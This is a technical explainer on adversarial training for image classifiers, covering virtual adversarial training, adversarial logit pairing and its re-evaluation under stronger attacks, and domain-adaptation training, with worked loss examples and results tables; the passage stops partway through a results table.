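On unlabelled images, a network can also reduce the KL divergence to zero by giving every class the same probability, because no label loss penalises it for this. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used VAT's KL term for robust training. Without a fixed target of some kind, their networks learned to predict uniform probabilities on the unlabelled training images, and test accuracy stayed close to random guessing. But Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, let gradients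 flow through the target in a similar method, and fixing it made no difference to their results. Uesato and colleagues describe their observation as less carefully examined than their main results, so the collapse may depend on the training set-up. Fixing the target is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort.

### Results on clean data

The natural control for VAT is to skip the power iteration and use the random starting direction (K = 0), which Miyato and colleagues call random perturbation training. It applies the same KL penalty but smooths the network equally in all directions. In the logistic example, a random direction gives half of VAT's penalty on average, because there are two inputs and only one direction changes the output. With 3,072 inputs and one such direction, it would give 1/3,072 of the penalty on average.

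The table shows the test errors from 2017. VAT used one power iteration and λ = 1 throughout. The CIFAR-10 network was larger with 50,000 labels than with 4,000. The first two rows use only labelled images, while the others add the rest of the training set without labels.

| Dataset | Labelled images | No perturbation (%) | Random perturbation (%) | VAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
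| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | – | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

VAT beat random perturbation every time, and by the most where labels were scarcest. With 100 MNIST labels, the results of random perturbation also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points against 0.03 for VAT. A 2015 experiment better shows what the unlabelled images contribute. With 100 labels, an ordinary network had an error of 21.98%, and VAT reduced it to 2.33%.

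When all the MNIST labels were available, VAT was only slightly more accurate than ordinary adversarial training. One-step adversarial training in the L2 norm had an error of 0.71%, compared with 0.64% for VAT, a difference of seven mistakes in 10,000 digits. The standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points. VAT's ability to use unlabelled data seems to be a better argument for using it.

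For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Miyato and colleagues also tried adding entropy minimisation, a second term that needs no labels:

−Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0.69 for probabilities of (0.50, 0.50) and 0.33 for (0.90, 0.10), so minimising it makes the network's predictions more confident. This complements VAT, which does not penalise uncertain predictions on its own. On a larger network, adding entropy minimisation to VAT reduced the error from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN. Adding shifted and mirrored training images lowered the errors further to 10.55% and 3.86%, the best published results at the time.

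Other methods soon did better. *Manifold attack* (2020) compares methods that use unlabelled data, and lists errors on CIFAR-10 of 36.03% for VAT and 11.08% for MixMatch, a 2019 method that blends pairs of images. VAT's perturbations were still useful as a component. *FixMatch* (2020) uses the network's confident predictions on lightly altered images as labels for heavily altered versions. Using VAT to make the heavy alterations gave a much lower error than VAT alone on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels.

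### The effects of ε, K and random noise

When ε is small, the penalty for each image is about λ · ½ε²μ₁. Doubling ε then has the same effect as multiplying λ by four, so tuning both adds little. Miyato and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best on MNIST and then tuned only ε. The equivalence becomes less accurate as ε grows. In the worked case, doubling ε to 0.4 raises the approximation from 0.125 to 0.50 but the exact KL divergence only from 0.120 to 0.43.

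On CIFAR-10, the best ε was so large that the perturbed images were close to unrecognisable. The error rose again at larger values, which Miyato and colleagues attribute to the network smoothing its output over images that no longer looked natural.

Running more than one power iteration did not help. As the number of iterations K increased, the KL divergence found by the search rose sharply between K = 0 and K = 1 and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four, differences well within the variation between runs.

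Experiments on MNIST give good evidence that VAT's choice of direction matters in itself, and that VAT doesn't beat random perturbation only because its training signal is less noisy. A random direction only sometimes hits a sensitive part of the network, so the gradient varies more from one update to the next. Its relative standard deviation was up to three times as large as VAT's. To reduce this noise, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update, which divides the noise from the random directions by three. They also gave the random method its own best λ, which was 7, but it still did worse than VAT with λ = 1.

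### Does VAT make a network robust?

The 2017 paper includes one direct test of robustness. Miyato and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without VAT, generated virtual adversarial examples from each network, and tested both networks on both sets. At perturbation sizes around 1, where the images looked corrupted but were still recognisable, the VAT network made far fewer mistakes, including on the examples generated from its own weights. (These sizes are not comparable with the usual L2 budgets, because the images had first gone through whitening, which rescales pixel values and removes correlations between them.)

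This shows that VAT worked against the kind of perturbation it trained on, but not that it would resist PGD. The test used a one-step search, so it could have missed a failure like catastrophic overfitting. The search also measures the curvature within a millionth of a unit of the clean image and, unlike PGD, assumes that the same direction is still the worst one at distance ε. The perturbations were limited in L2 length, so the test didn't measure how the network would do under an L∞ attack.

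The approximation ½ rᵀHr has the same value for r and −r, so the random starting direction determines the sign of VAT's perturbation, even though one sign may be more harmful than the other. In the logistic classifier example, with a cat picture at p = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, one direction lowers the cat probability to 0.42, so the classifier labels the picture a dog. The opposite direction raises it to 0.99. VAT uses the harmless direction half the time, while FGSM with the correct label always uses the harmful one. This may not matter much for training, since the starting direction changes at every update, but it makes VAT a weak attack for measuring robustness.

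Two later experiments adapted VAT to the L∞ norm and tested it with stronger attacks. Uesato and colleagues replaced the power iteration with a single FGSM step and compared this with a similar method that took ten PGD steps. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the ten-step method was 6.4 points more accurate under a 20-step attack at 8/255. On SVHN, with a much smaller perturbation budget of 0.01, the difference was 1.6 points. The one-step version still beat methods that used only the labelled images, by about 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN. So VAT's loss can contribute to robustness, but the one-step search limits the gain at a realistic budget. TRADES, published earlier in 2019, had already paired almost the same KL term with PGD.

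Carmon and colleagues also used PGD to find the perturbation, and added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. They tested with 40 PGD steps and five restarts at 8/255. The VAT-like method reached 53.6% robust accuracy, compared with 52.1% for the same network without the extra images. On a larger network it reached 56.5%. Another method, which used a separate network to give the unlabelled images fixed labels before training, reached 62.5% on the larger network. Carmon and colleagues suggest that the fixed labels worked better either because they were mostly correct or because a robustly trained network is never accurate enough on clean images to learn well from its own predictions.

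Entropy minimisation was harmful here, although it is useful for clean accuracy elsewhere. Raising its weight from 0 to 0.6 reduced robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4%, and a weight of 3 reduced it to 15.4%. Clean accuracy also fell to 19.1%, so the network had largely stopped working as a classifier.

Both experiments changed how VAT searches for perturbations, so they do not show how a network trained with the original method would perform under PGD. Given how much the ten-step search improved on one step, such a network seems unlikely to have high robust accuracy at 8/255.

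### From images to text and language models

VAT cannot perturb text directly because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed slightly. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed the word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. The perturbation r covers the embeddings of the whole text at once. They rescaled all embeddings to a standard mean and variance because the network could otherwise learn embeddings so large that a perturbation of length ε would hardly matter.

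They trained a network first to predict text, then to classify reviews and articles. On IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the error was 7.39% without perturbations, 6.78% with random perturbations on all reviews, 6.21% with label-based adversarial training and 5.91% with VAT. VAT also improved the word embeddings. Words such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings were close together before VAT. "Good" was the fourth-nearest word to "bad" before VAT and the 36th-nearest after it.

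VAT raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, from 17.9% to 19.1%. The training data had only 9,596 labelled snippets, compared with 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues think the KL term overwhelmed the label loss, making the network's predictions more stable but less accurate. Adding label-based adversarial training to VAT reduced the error to 16.6%.

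Miyato and colleagues did not intend this version as a defence. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no actual word, so an attacker who can only submit text cannot produce it. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) partly addressed this mismatch with a variant, iVAT-Text, that moves embeddings only in the directions of other words, so a person can read a perturbation as a tendency to replace one word with another.

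Researchers have since used the same approach to fine-tune language models, which means training an already capable model further on a particular task. Token-aware VAT (2021) limits the perturbation of each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, rather than setting one limit for the whole text. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still used it as a baseline defence for language models.

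In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) perturb embeddings while fine-tuning only a small part of a model's weights, as in LoRA. They aim to make models cope with typos, swapped words and unfamiliar kinds of text when training data are scarce. They avoid random noise mainly for the reason Miyato and colleagues gave, that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss. But they replace VAT's KL term with the label loss, both to find the perturbation and to train on it, so their method cannot learn from unlabelled text.

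VAT still appears in surveys such as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which lists it under regularisation. Regularisation usually takes less computation than adversarial training but can give weaker protection against targeted attacks.

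## Adversarial logit pairing and what stronger attacks found

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) combines a consistency regulariser like VAT's with PGD, a much stronger attack than VAT's one-step search. Kannan and colleagues reported in 2018 that ALP gave 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet, where earlier defences had almost none. A few months later, a longer PGD attack reduced the accuracy of a released ALP network to 0.6%. The two figures come from different networks, so the second does not by itself disprove the first, but in later tests ALP had at most a small advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

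### The pairing term

ALP starts from M-PGD, the mixture of clean images and PGD examples, and adds the squared distance between the logits of each clean image and those of its perturbed version. For a batch of m images, the loss is

(M-PGD loss) + λ · (1/m) Σ_i ‖z(x_i) − z(x'_i)‖²

where z(x_i) is the list of logits for image i. At each update, PGD searches for x' using the label loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. The network then computes logits for both versions, and the update reduces the label losses and the distance together.

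Suppose the cat and dog logits are 1.1 and −1.1 for a clean cat picture, which gives a cat probability of 0.90, and both are 0 for the perturbed version, which gives 0.50. The average cross-entropy over the two pictures is 0.40, and the squared distance between their logits is 1.1² + 1.1² = 2.42. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.40 + 0.5 × 2.42 = 1.61.

The pairing term encourages the network to produce similar logits for each perturbed image and its original, which mixed training does not do. Kannan and colleagues expected this to make the network rely more on features that matter, such as the position of a cat's ears, than on features that a small perturbation can change.

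The term also penalizes changes that don't affect the label loss. In the earlier three-class example, the perturbation swaps the probabilities of dog (0.39) and frog (0.01) but leaves the probability of cat unchanged. If the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, the squared distance is 2 × (ln 39)² ≈ 27.

VAT holds the clean output fixed, while ALP lets both the clean and perturbed outputs change. Kannan and colleagues describe pairing as passing knowledge between clean and perturbed images in both directions. In their MNIST experiments, ALP did better than VAT's KL term at several settings. But the network can reduce the distance between the two outputs by weakening its predictions on clean images as well as by improving its predictions on perturbed images.

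The distance also depends on which x' PGD finds. If the loss surface around an image stops PGD early, x' will have nearly the same logits as x, and the pairing term will be small even if a damaging perturbation exists elsewhere in the budget. So the training objective can reward gradient masking as well as robustness.

### Pairing clean images at random

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two defences that need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing (CLP) adds random noise to the training images, pairs them at random and penalises the squared distance between the logits in each pair. Logit squeezing also adds noise, but penalises the squared length of each image's logit vector, ‖z(x)‖². Both take little more computation than ordinary training and far less than PGD training.

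The reported results were surprisingly good for methods that need less computation than M-PGD. On MNIST, logit squeezing scored 86.4% under white-box PGD, compared with 93.2% for M-PGD. On SVHN, CLP scored 39.1% under ten PGD steps at 12/255, compared with 44.4% for M-PGD. Under black-box attacks, the two methods scored slightly higher than M-PGD, with 96.8% versus 96.0% on MNIST and 55.8% versus 55.4% on SVHN. Kannan and colleagues hoped that CLP would lead to further defences that were "essentially free".

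These results should have raised doubts about the explanation for ALP, because the argument about matching a perturbed cat to its own original does not apply to CLP. CLP pairs random images, and with ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs contain images of different classes. It therefore rewards the network for giving a 3 and an 8 similar logits, which is the opposite of what a classifier needs. The pairs also contain no information about which small changes to an image cause misclassification.

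What CLP does penalise is the spread of the logits. For two images x₁ and x₂ drawn independently,

E ‖z(x₁) − z(x₂)‖² = 2 · Σ_c Var(z_c)

where z_c is the logit for class c. Halving every logit divides this penalty by four, and does the same to the squeezing penalty. But it leaves the network's decision on every possible image unchanged, so the same perturbations still fool it. A smaller penalty is therefore no sign of a more robust network.

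This means that the high PGD accuracy of CLP and squeezing needed another explanation, and gradient masking was an obvious candidate. It doesn't prove that the two methods are useless, because training can change more than the scale of the logits. Training with random noise and neither penalty also raised PGD accuracy on MNIST, from nearly zero to about 25%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might improve robustness, but it could also have been a sign that their attack was easy to resist.

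### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues' main experiment used ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, four times the one Croce and Hein later used. For each test image, PGD took at most ten steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Any wrong label counted as an error, even if it wasn't the target class. An Inception-v3 network (a standard image classifier) scored 3.9% when trained with M-PGD and 27.9% when trained with ALP. The best earlier result was 1.5%.

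ALP also worked with another network design, ResNet-101, which scored 30.2%. On the same network, label smoothing, which trains towards softened labels such as 90% cat instead of 100%, scored 1.6%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, scored 0.1%. With ALP, clean accuracy fell slightly, to 72%. Perturbed images made using ALP networks also reduced the accuracy of a network defended by ensemble adversarial training, then the best black-box defence on ImageNet, from 66.6% to 47.1%.

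Targeted attacks are common on ImageNet because it has many similar classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and an untargeted attack can succeed just by changing the predicted breed. But targeted attacks are also easier to defend against. A random target is usually an unrelated object, and pushing an image of a terrier towards "teapot" may leave it classified as a terrier even when a small change in another direction would have got it classified as a spaniel. Ten steps is also very few for reaching a distant class, especially if the loss surface is uneven.

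Kannan and colleagues wrote that they had no proof that adversarial logit pairing was robust, that it was not yet enough to secure a real system, and that someone could develop attacks against it.

### From 27.9% to 0.6%

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They first used the evaluation program from that release and found that raising PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if it no longer improved.

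At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the targeted attack made the ALP network choose the attacker's class for 98.6% of images, and only 0.6% kept their correct label. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correct. A network with no defence also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget. The only protection ALP provided was that the attack needed more steps.

Plots of the loss around test images suggested why. Engstrom and colleagues moved each image along the sign of the loss gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the loss at each point. Around some images, the ALP network's loss surface was bumpier than the ordinary network's, with unusually low loss close to the image. PGD can get stuck on such a surface, or need many small steps to cross it.

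They also had three objections to how Kannan and colleagues trained and tested ALP. One was that the loss includes clean images, while the min-max objective trains only on the worst perturbed ones. M-PGD's loss also includes clean images, so this difference cannot explain why ALP looked so much better than M-PGD under a short attack.

Another objection was that the perturbed examples used in ImageNet training might be far from the worst case that the min-max objective requires. Kannan and colleagues generated them with targeted PGD, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class and doesn't directly raise the loss for the right one.

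The remaining objection was that testing a defence only against attacks with random targets gives weaker evidence of robustness than testing it against untargeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues justified their use of targeted attacks by citing Athalye and colleagues, who had recommended them on ImageNet. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that the recommendation was meant for people evaluating attacks. Forcing a model to predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so an attack that can do it is stronger, but a defence that prevents only this is weaker than one that also stops untargeted attacks.

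In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that different, unreleased networks had produced the figures in their paper, and that they were investigating those networks. Their reply fairly limits what the test proved. The broken network was a 50-layer ResNet working on images of 64 × 64 pixels, according to the code published as *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, while the 27.9% came from an Inception-v3.

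The released network was also trained differently from the version Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended, which combined pairing with M-PGD. According to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), the network's label loss used only clean examples, and perturbed images entered training only through the pairing term. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but the recommended version was not tested.

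It is unclear whether Kannan and colleagues formally withdrew the paper. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites it as a NIPS (now NeurIPS) 2018 paper, but ML Anthology's author page, *Kurakin, Alexey*, lists a different paper of his from that conference and not ALP. The paper may have been withdrawn, but the citation could also be wrong or the list incomplete. There is better evidence of how Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of Kannan's co-authors, came to see the evaluation. They also co-wrote the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, which cites both critical studies of logit pairing as examples of work that exposed incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

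### Was the comparison fair to adversarial training?

The ImageNet claim depended on a weak baseline as well as a short attack. Xie and colleagues showed a few months later that adversarial training works on ImageNet without pairing, although M-PGD's result of only 3.9% had suggested otherwise. They were mainly studying network layers that remove noise from internal signals, but they first adversarially trained ordinary ResNets as baselines, without these layers or pairing.

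Xie and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, using 30 steps of targeted PGD and starting the search from a random point in 80% of batches. They followed Kannan and colleagues' test, with random targets and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Against a ten-step attack, ResNet-101 was 49.7% accurate and the larger ResNet-152 was 52.5% accurate. Against a 2,000-step attack, ResNet-152's accuracy was still 39.2%, and further steps were barely lowering it by then. Its accuracy on clean images was 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

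Xie and colleagues caution that the two groups used different networks and code, so the gap does not measure the effect of pairing. But Kannan and colleagues' own ResNet-101 reached only 30.2% with ALP, so network depth is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Scale probably mattered, since training the plain ResNet-101 took 128 GPUs about 38 hours. The results also show that targeted training does not necessarily ruin a network, although they do not show whether untargeted training would have been better.

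### Larger steps and thousands of restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested CLP and logit squeezing, which the ImageNet experiment had left out. Kannan and colleagues had released no networks for either method, so Mosbach's group trained their own, along with ALP networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two, and each test used 1,000 images.

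A search over PGD's settings produced a stronger attack on MNIST. The default attack took 40 steps of 0.01, while the stronger one took 200 steps of about 0.2, each nearly two thirds of the perturbation budget. Steps this large are usually too coarse, but when the loss surface has many small bumps, they can get past a bump that would trap a smaller step. The logit squeezing network's accuracy fell from 70.6% under the default attack to 39.0% under the stronger one, and to 5.0% when the stronger attack was repeated from 10,000 random starting points. The corresponding figures for clean logit pairing (CLP) were 62.4%, 29.1% and 4.1%.

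Restarts matter most when few starting points lead to a successful perturbation. If only one in 1,000 does, a single run misses it 99.9% of the time, but the chance that 10,000 independent runs all miss it is about one in 22,000. Mosbach and colleagues found images like this when they plotted the final loss of every run. Most runs ended below the loss that guarantees a mistake, and a few ended far above it.

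This attack needed up to two million gradient steps for each image, and the code page *evaluating logit pairing methods* includes a request for attacks that need less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced one, which uses no gradients and is now part of AutoAttack. A single run of up to 20,000 queries reduced the accuracy of the same MNIST networks to 2.6% for logit squeezing and 6.1% for CLP. This gradient-free run matched or beat 10,000 gradient-based runs on logit squeezing and came close on CLP, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

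Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope by comparing the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. It was not enough, leaving the squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy. Following an estimated slope can get an attack stuck in the same places as following the exact one, whereas Square Attack tries large changes to whole patches of the image and keeps any that help.

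### Which ALP gains held up

ALP did better than related methods that need less computation. The table shows Mosbach and colleagues' results with the label loss computed on clean images only, on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images, or on perturbed images only. Each cell gives the accuracy without pairing, then with it. The default attack used 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The strongest attack used more and larger steps, with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The Tiny ImageNet networks were trained on targeted attacks and tested against attacks with random targets.

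| Dataset and label loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Default PGD (%) | Strongest PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.2 → 98.5 | 0.0 → 96.0 | 0.0 → 88.9 |
| MNIST, mixed | 99.1 → 98.3 | 95.6 → 97.2 | 88.2 → 89.9 |
| MNIST, perturbed | 98.9 → 98.4 | 95.2 → 96.6 | 88.0 → 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 83.0 → 71.5 | 0.0 → 23.6 | 0.0 → 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 73.8 → 70.4 | 18.6 → 21.8 | 7.3 → 10.5 |
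| CIFAR-10, perturbed | 65.7 → 65.7 | 16.0 → 19.0 | 6.7 → 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 53.0 → 53.5 | 3.9 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed | 46.3 → 45.2 | 25.1 → 26.3 | 9.4 → 13.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, perturbed | 41.2 → 37.0 | 25.5 → 25.4 | 16.3 → 16.5 |

The MNIST result with a clean label loss is the best evidence for pairing. The network was trained with labels only on clean images, but it reached 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as adversarial training. So the pairing term can make a network robust through its predictions on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, the same method had almost no accuracy left under attack, which agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues found on ImageNet.

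Adding pairing to mixed training improved robust accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The MNIST gain is small enough to be chance in a test of 1,000 images. The Tiny ImageNet gain, from 9.4% to 13.5%, is harder to attribute to chance, though it seems to come from one training run of each kind. It was also larger under the strongest attack than under the default (1.2 points), whereas it should have shrunk if the whole benefit came from defeating short attacks.

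The benefit of pairing disappeared when the label loss was applied only to perturbed images. On Tiny ImageNet, pairing raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%, a difference of two images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, pairing looked helpful under the default attack but slightly harmful under the strongest. Mixed training probably puts too little weight on perturbed examples, and pairing makes up for some of that. Training only on perturbed examples leaves much less for pairing to correct.

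Changing the training attack made at least as much difference as pairing. When Mosbach and colleagues used untargeted PGD for mixed training on Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy was 17.9% and clean accuracy was 54.7% without pairing. Both figures were higher than for any combination with targeted training in the table. Adding pairing raised robust accuracy to 20.1% but cut clean accuracy to 37.4%. The mixed-training results support Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted training, but when the label loss used only perturbed images, untargeted training did worse than targeted, with 12.5% robust accuracy and 19.6% clean accuracy.

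Mosbach and colleagues also tested another network released by Kannan and colleagues, which was trained on ImageNet and then adapted to Tiny ImageNet with ALP and a clean label loss. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6% under the strongest attack. They left open whether the smaller gains from combining ALP with adversarial training reflected real robustness or a remaining distortion of the loss surface. Plots of the loss surface were not enough to resolve this question. On MNIST, the ALP network trained with a clean label loss had a peak in the loss at the original image, which suggests that gradient attacks may struggle, but the network still withstood an attack with 10,000 restarts.

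### Pairing as a limit on logit size

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, offered another explanation for ALP's results, which is that much of the effect comes from keeping the logits small. On the cat picture with clean logits of 1.1 and −1.1 and perturbed logits of 0 and 0, the pairing term raises the perturbed cat logit and lowers the perturbed dog logit, but the label loss on the perturbed image already does both. Pairing adds pressure to lower the clean cat logit and raise the clean dog logit, which brings both closer to zero.

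Expanding the squared distance makes the two effects visible:

‖z(x) − z(x')‖² = ‖z(x)‖² + ‖z(x')‖² − 2 z(x)·z(x')

The squared lengths are the logit squeezing penalty, applied to both images. Only the last term compares the two outputs. Multiplying all logits by a scale γ multiplies the distance by γ², so if the outputs differ, the network can reduce the distance by shrinking γ.

In the cat example, halving all logits reduces the squared distance from 2.42 to about 0.61. The average cross-entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.49 because the clean prediction is less confident, but with λ = 0.5, the total loss still falls from 1.61 to 0.79. Halving the logits doesn't change any predicted class, so a lower ALP loss may be weak evidence of robustness.

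To test this explanation, Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. ALP reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. They also added logit squeezing to ordinary PGD training. At the best squeezing strength, this gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under a ten-step attack. Adding squeezing to ALP made robustness worse at every strength they tried, which suggests that ALP was already limiting the logits enough.

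This is good evidence that logit size affects ALP's measured advantage, but small logits can make a network look more robust than it is under a ten-step attack. A network trained only on clean images with strong label smoothing, which also limits the logits, scored 41.7% under ten PGD steps but only 7.2% under 1,000. The squeezing experiment may therefore have explained half of an improvement that was itself partly due to gradient masking.

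Summers and Dinneen checked ALP itself with longer and gradient-free attacks, using a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. Both networks here trained only on perturbed examples:

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | PGD, 1,000 steps (%) | SPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 75.8 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| PGD training with ALP | 74.0 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.1 |

Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps hardly changed the results, so ALP did not collapse here as it had on ImageNet. But its lead shrank from about three points to 0.7 under SPSA. They concluded that ALP probably masks gradients to some extent, which even 1,000 PGD steps cannot detect, but still gives a real gain. That gain is doubtful because they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, so the remaining lead is seven images, well within chance. SPSA had also failed to expose the weakness of logit squeezing on MNIST.

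They then penalised the two effects separately, with one term for the difference between the outputs and another, with its own weight, for logit size. The first term is a cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which penalises large logits much less than the squared distance does. This version was 1.9 points more accurate than ALP under ten-step PGD, although a ten-step result is weak evidence of an improvement. The design is more useful for research because each effect can be tuned separately.

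ALP therefore still offers a modest benefit when the label loss includes clean images. There is little reason to add the squared distance when training on strong perturbed examples alone, since the gain is close to zero under the best tests and clean accuracy often falls. The case for CLP and logit squeezing as defences is even weaker. The general idea of pairing survived, and later methods still built on ALP, including *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020), which questioned whether the same pairing target suits every image.

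## Adversarial training as domain adaptation

VAT and ALP compare each perturbed image with its own original, while adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA) compares the statistics of a whole batch of clean images with those of the perturbed versions. Song, He and colleagues proposed ATDA in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* to make low-compute, one-step training more robust to stronger attacks. It worked at the small perturbation budgets they tested, but in a 2020 re-test at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, its accuracy under PGD was only 8%.

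### Clean and perturbed images as two domains

A classifier trained on one kind of picture often does worse on another. For example, a network that learned to recognise products from studio photographs may fail on customers' phone snapshots. Domain adaptation tries to reduce this loss of accuracy. The studio photographs are the source domain, which has plenty of labels, and the snapshots are the target domain, which has few or none. A common approach is to train the network so that its activations have similar statistics on both domains. What it learned about classifying the source domain should then carry over to the target domain.

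Song and colleagues treat clean images as the source domain and perturbed images as the target domain. Perturbed images keep their original labels, so labels are not scarce, but one-step attacks provide little variety. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so its examples always lie on the edge of the allowed region, whereas PGD can stop anywhere inside it. Training on FGSM examples therefore uses only a narrow sample of the target domain. Song and colleagues hoped that aligning the two domains would also help the model classify perturbed images that FGSM never produces.

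### The ATDA loss

ATDA aligns the logits z(x). Take a batch of m clean images and their m perturbed versions, with k classes. The first term, correlation alignment (CORAL), compares covariance matrices:

L_CORAL = (1/k²) · ‖C_clean − C_pert‖₁

C_clean is the k × k covariance matrix of the logits across the clean images, and C_pert is the corresponding matrix for the perturbed images. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

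The second term compares the mean logits:

L_MMD = (1/k) · ‖ (1/m) Σ_i z(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_i z(x'_i) ‖₁

Suppose a batch has one cat picture with cat and dog logits of 1.1 and −1.1, and one dog picture with −1.1 and 1.1. An attack reduces all four logits to 0. Each class's mean logit is 0 before and after the attack, so L_MMD is zero. But the clean logits vary between pictures and the perturbed ones don't, so L_CORAL is 1.21 if the covariance is computed by dividing by the number of images. If the attack had instead raised the dog logit by 1.1 on both pictures, L_CORAL would be zero and L_MMD would be 0.55.

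Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) usually refers to a stronger measure than the one ATDA uses. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard version, which compares images through a similarity function called a kernel. With a suitable kernel, the standard version is zero only if the two distributions are identical, whereas ATDA's version is zero whenever their means are equal.

Song and colleagues justify matching only means and covariances by assuming that the logits in each domain follow a normal distribution, which its mean and covariance fully determine. The assumption is doubtful for a good classifier, whose logits should form a separate cluster for each class.

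Neither term uses labels, so an attack that swapped the logits of cats and dogs could leave both at zero. The third term, the margin loss, addresses this problem. It keeps a centre c_j for each class, which is a running estimate of that class's typical logits, and penalises images that are not clearly closer to their own centre than to the others:

L_margin = 1/((k − 1) · 2m) · Σ_x Σ_{j≠y} softplus( ‖z(x) − c_y‖₁ − ‖z(x) − c_j‖₁ )

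The outer sum covers all 2m images, y is each image's correct label, and softplus(t) = ln(1 + exp(t)). If the cat centre is (1.1, −1.1) and the dog centre is (−1.1, 1.1), a clean cat picture with logits exactly at the cat centre contributes softplus(0 − 4.4) ≈ 0.01. A perturbed cat picture with logits of (0, 0) is equally far from both centres and contributes softplus(0) ≈ 0.69.

The centres move a little with every batch. For class j, with n_j clean and perturbed images in the batch,

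Δc_j = Σ_{x in class j} (c_j − z(x)) / (1 + n_j)

c_j ← c_j − 0.1 · Δc_j

With one clean cat at (1.1, −1.1) and one perturbed cat at (0, 0), the cat centre moves from (1.1, −1.1) to about (1.06, −1.06). The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a batch has no images of a class.

The full loss adds the three terms to the label losses on clean and perturbed images:

L(clean) + L(perturbed) + λ · (L_CORAL + L_MMD + L_margin), with λ = 1/3

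One training update runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Make a perturbed version of each with FGSM, using the label that the network predicts, to avoid label leaking.
3. Compute the logits of all images.
4. Update the class centres.
5. Compute the full loss and update the network's weights.

As with ALP, the network can reduce part of the penalty just by shrinking its logits. Halving them halves L_MMD and divides L_CORAL by four. The label losses and the margin loss counteract this, since both favour well-separated logits.

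### Results at small budgets

The table compares ATDA with standard one-step training, which uses the same mixture of clean and FGSM images without ATDA's three extra terms. Each cell gives the accuracy for standard training, then for ATDA. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

| Dataset | ε | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
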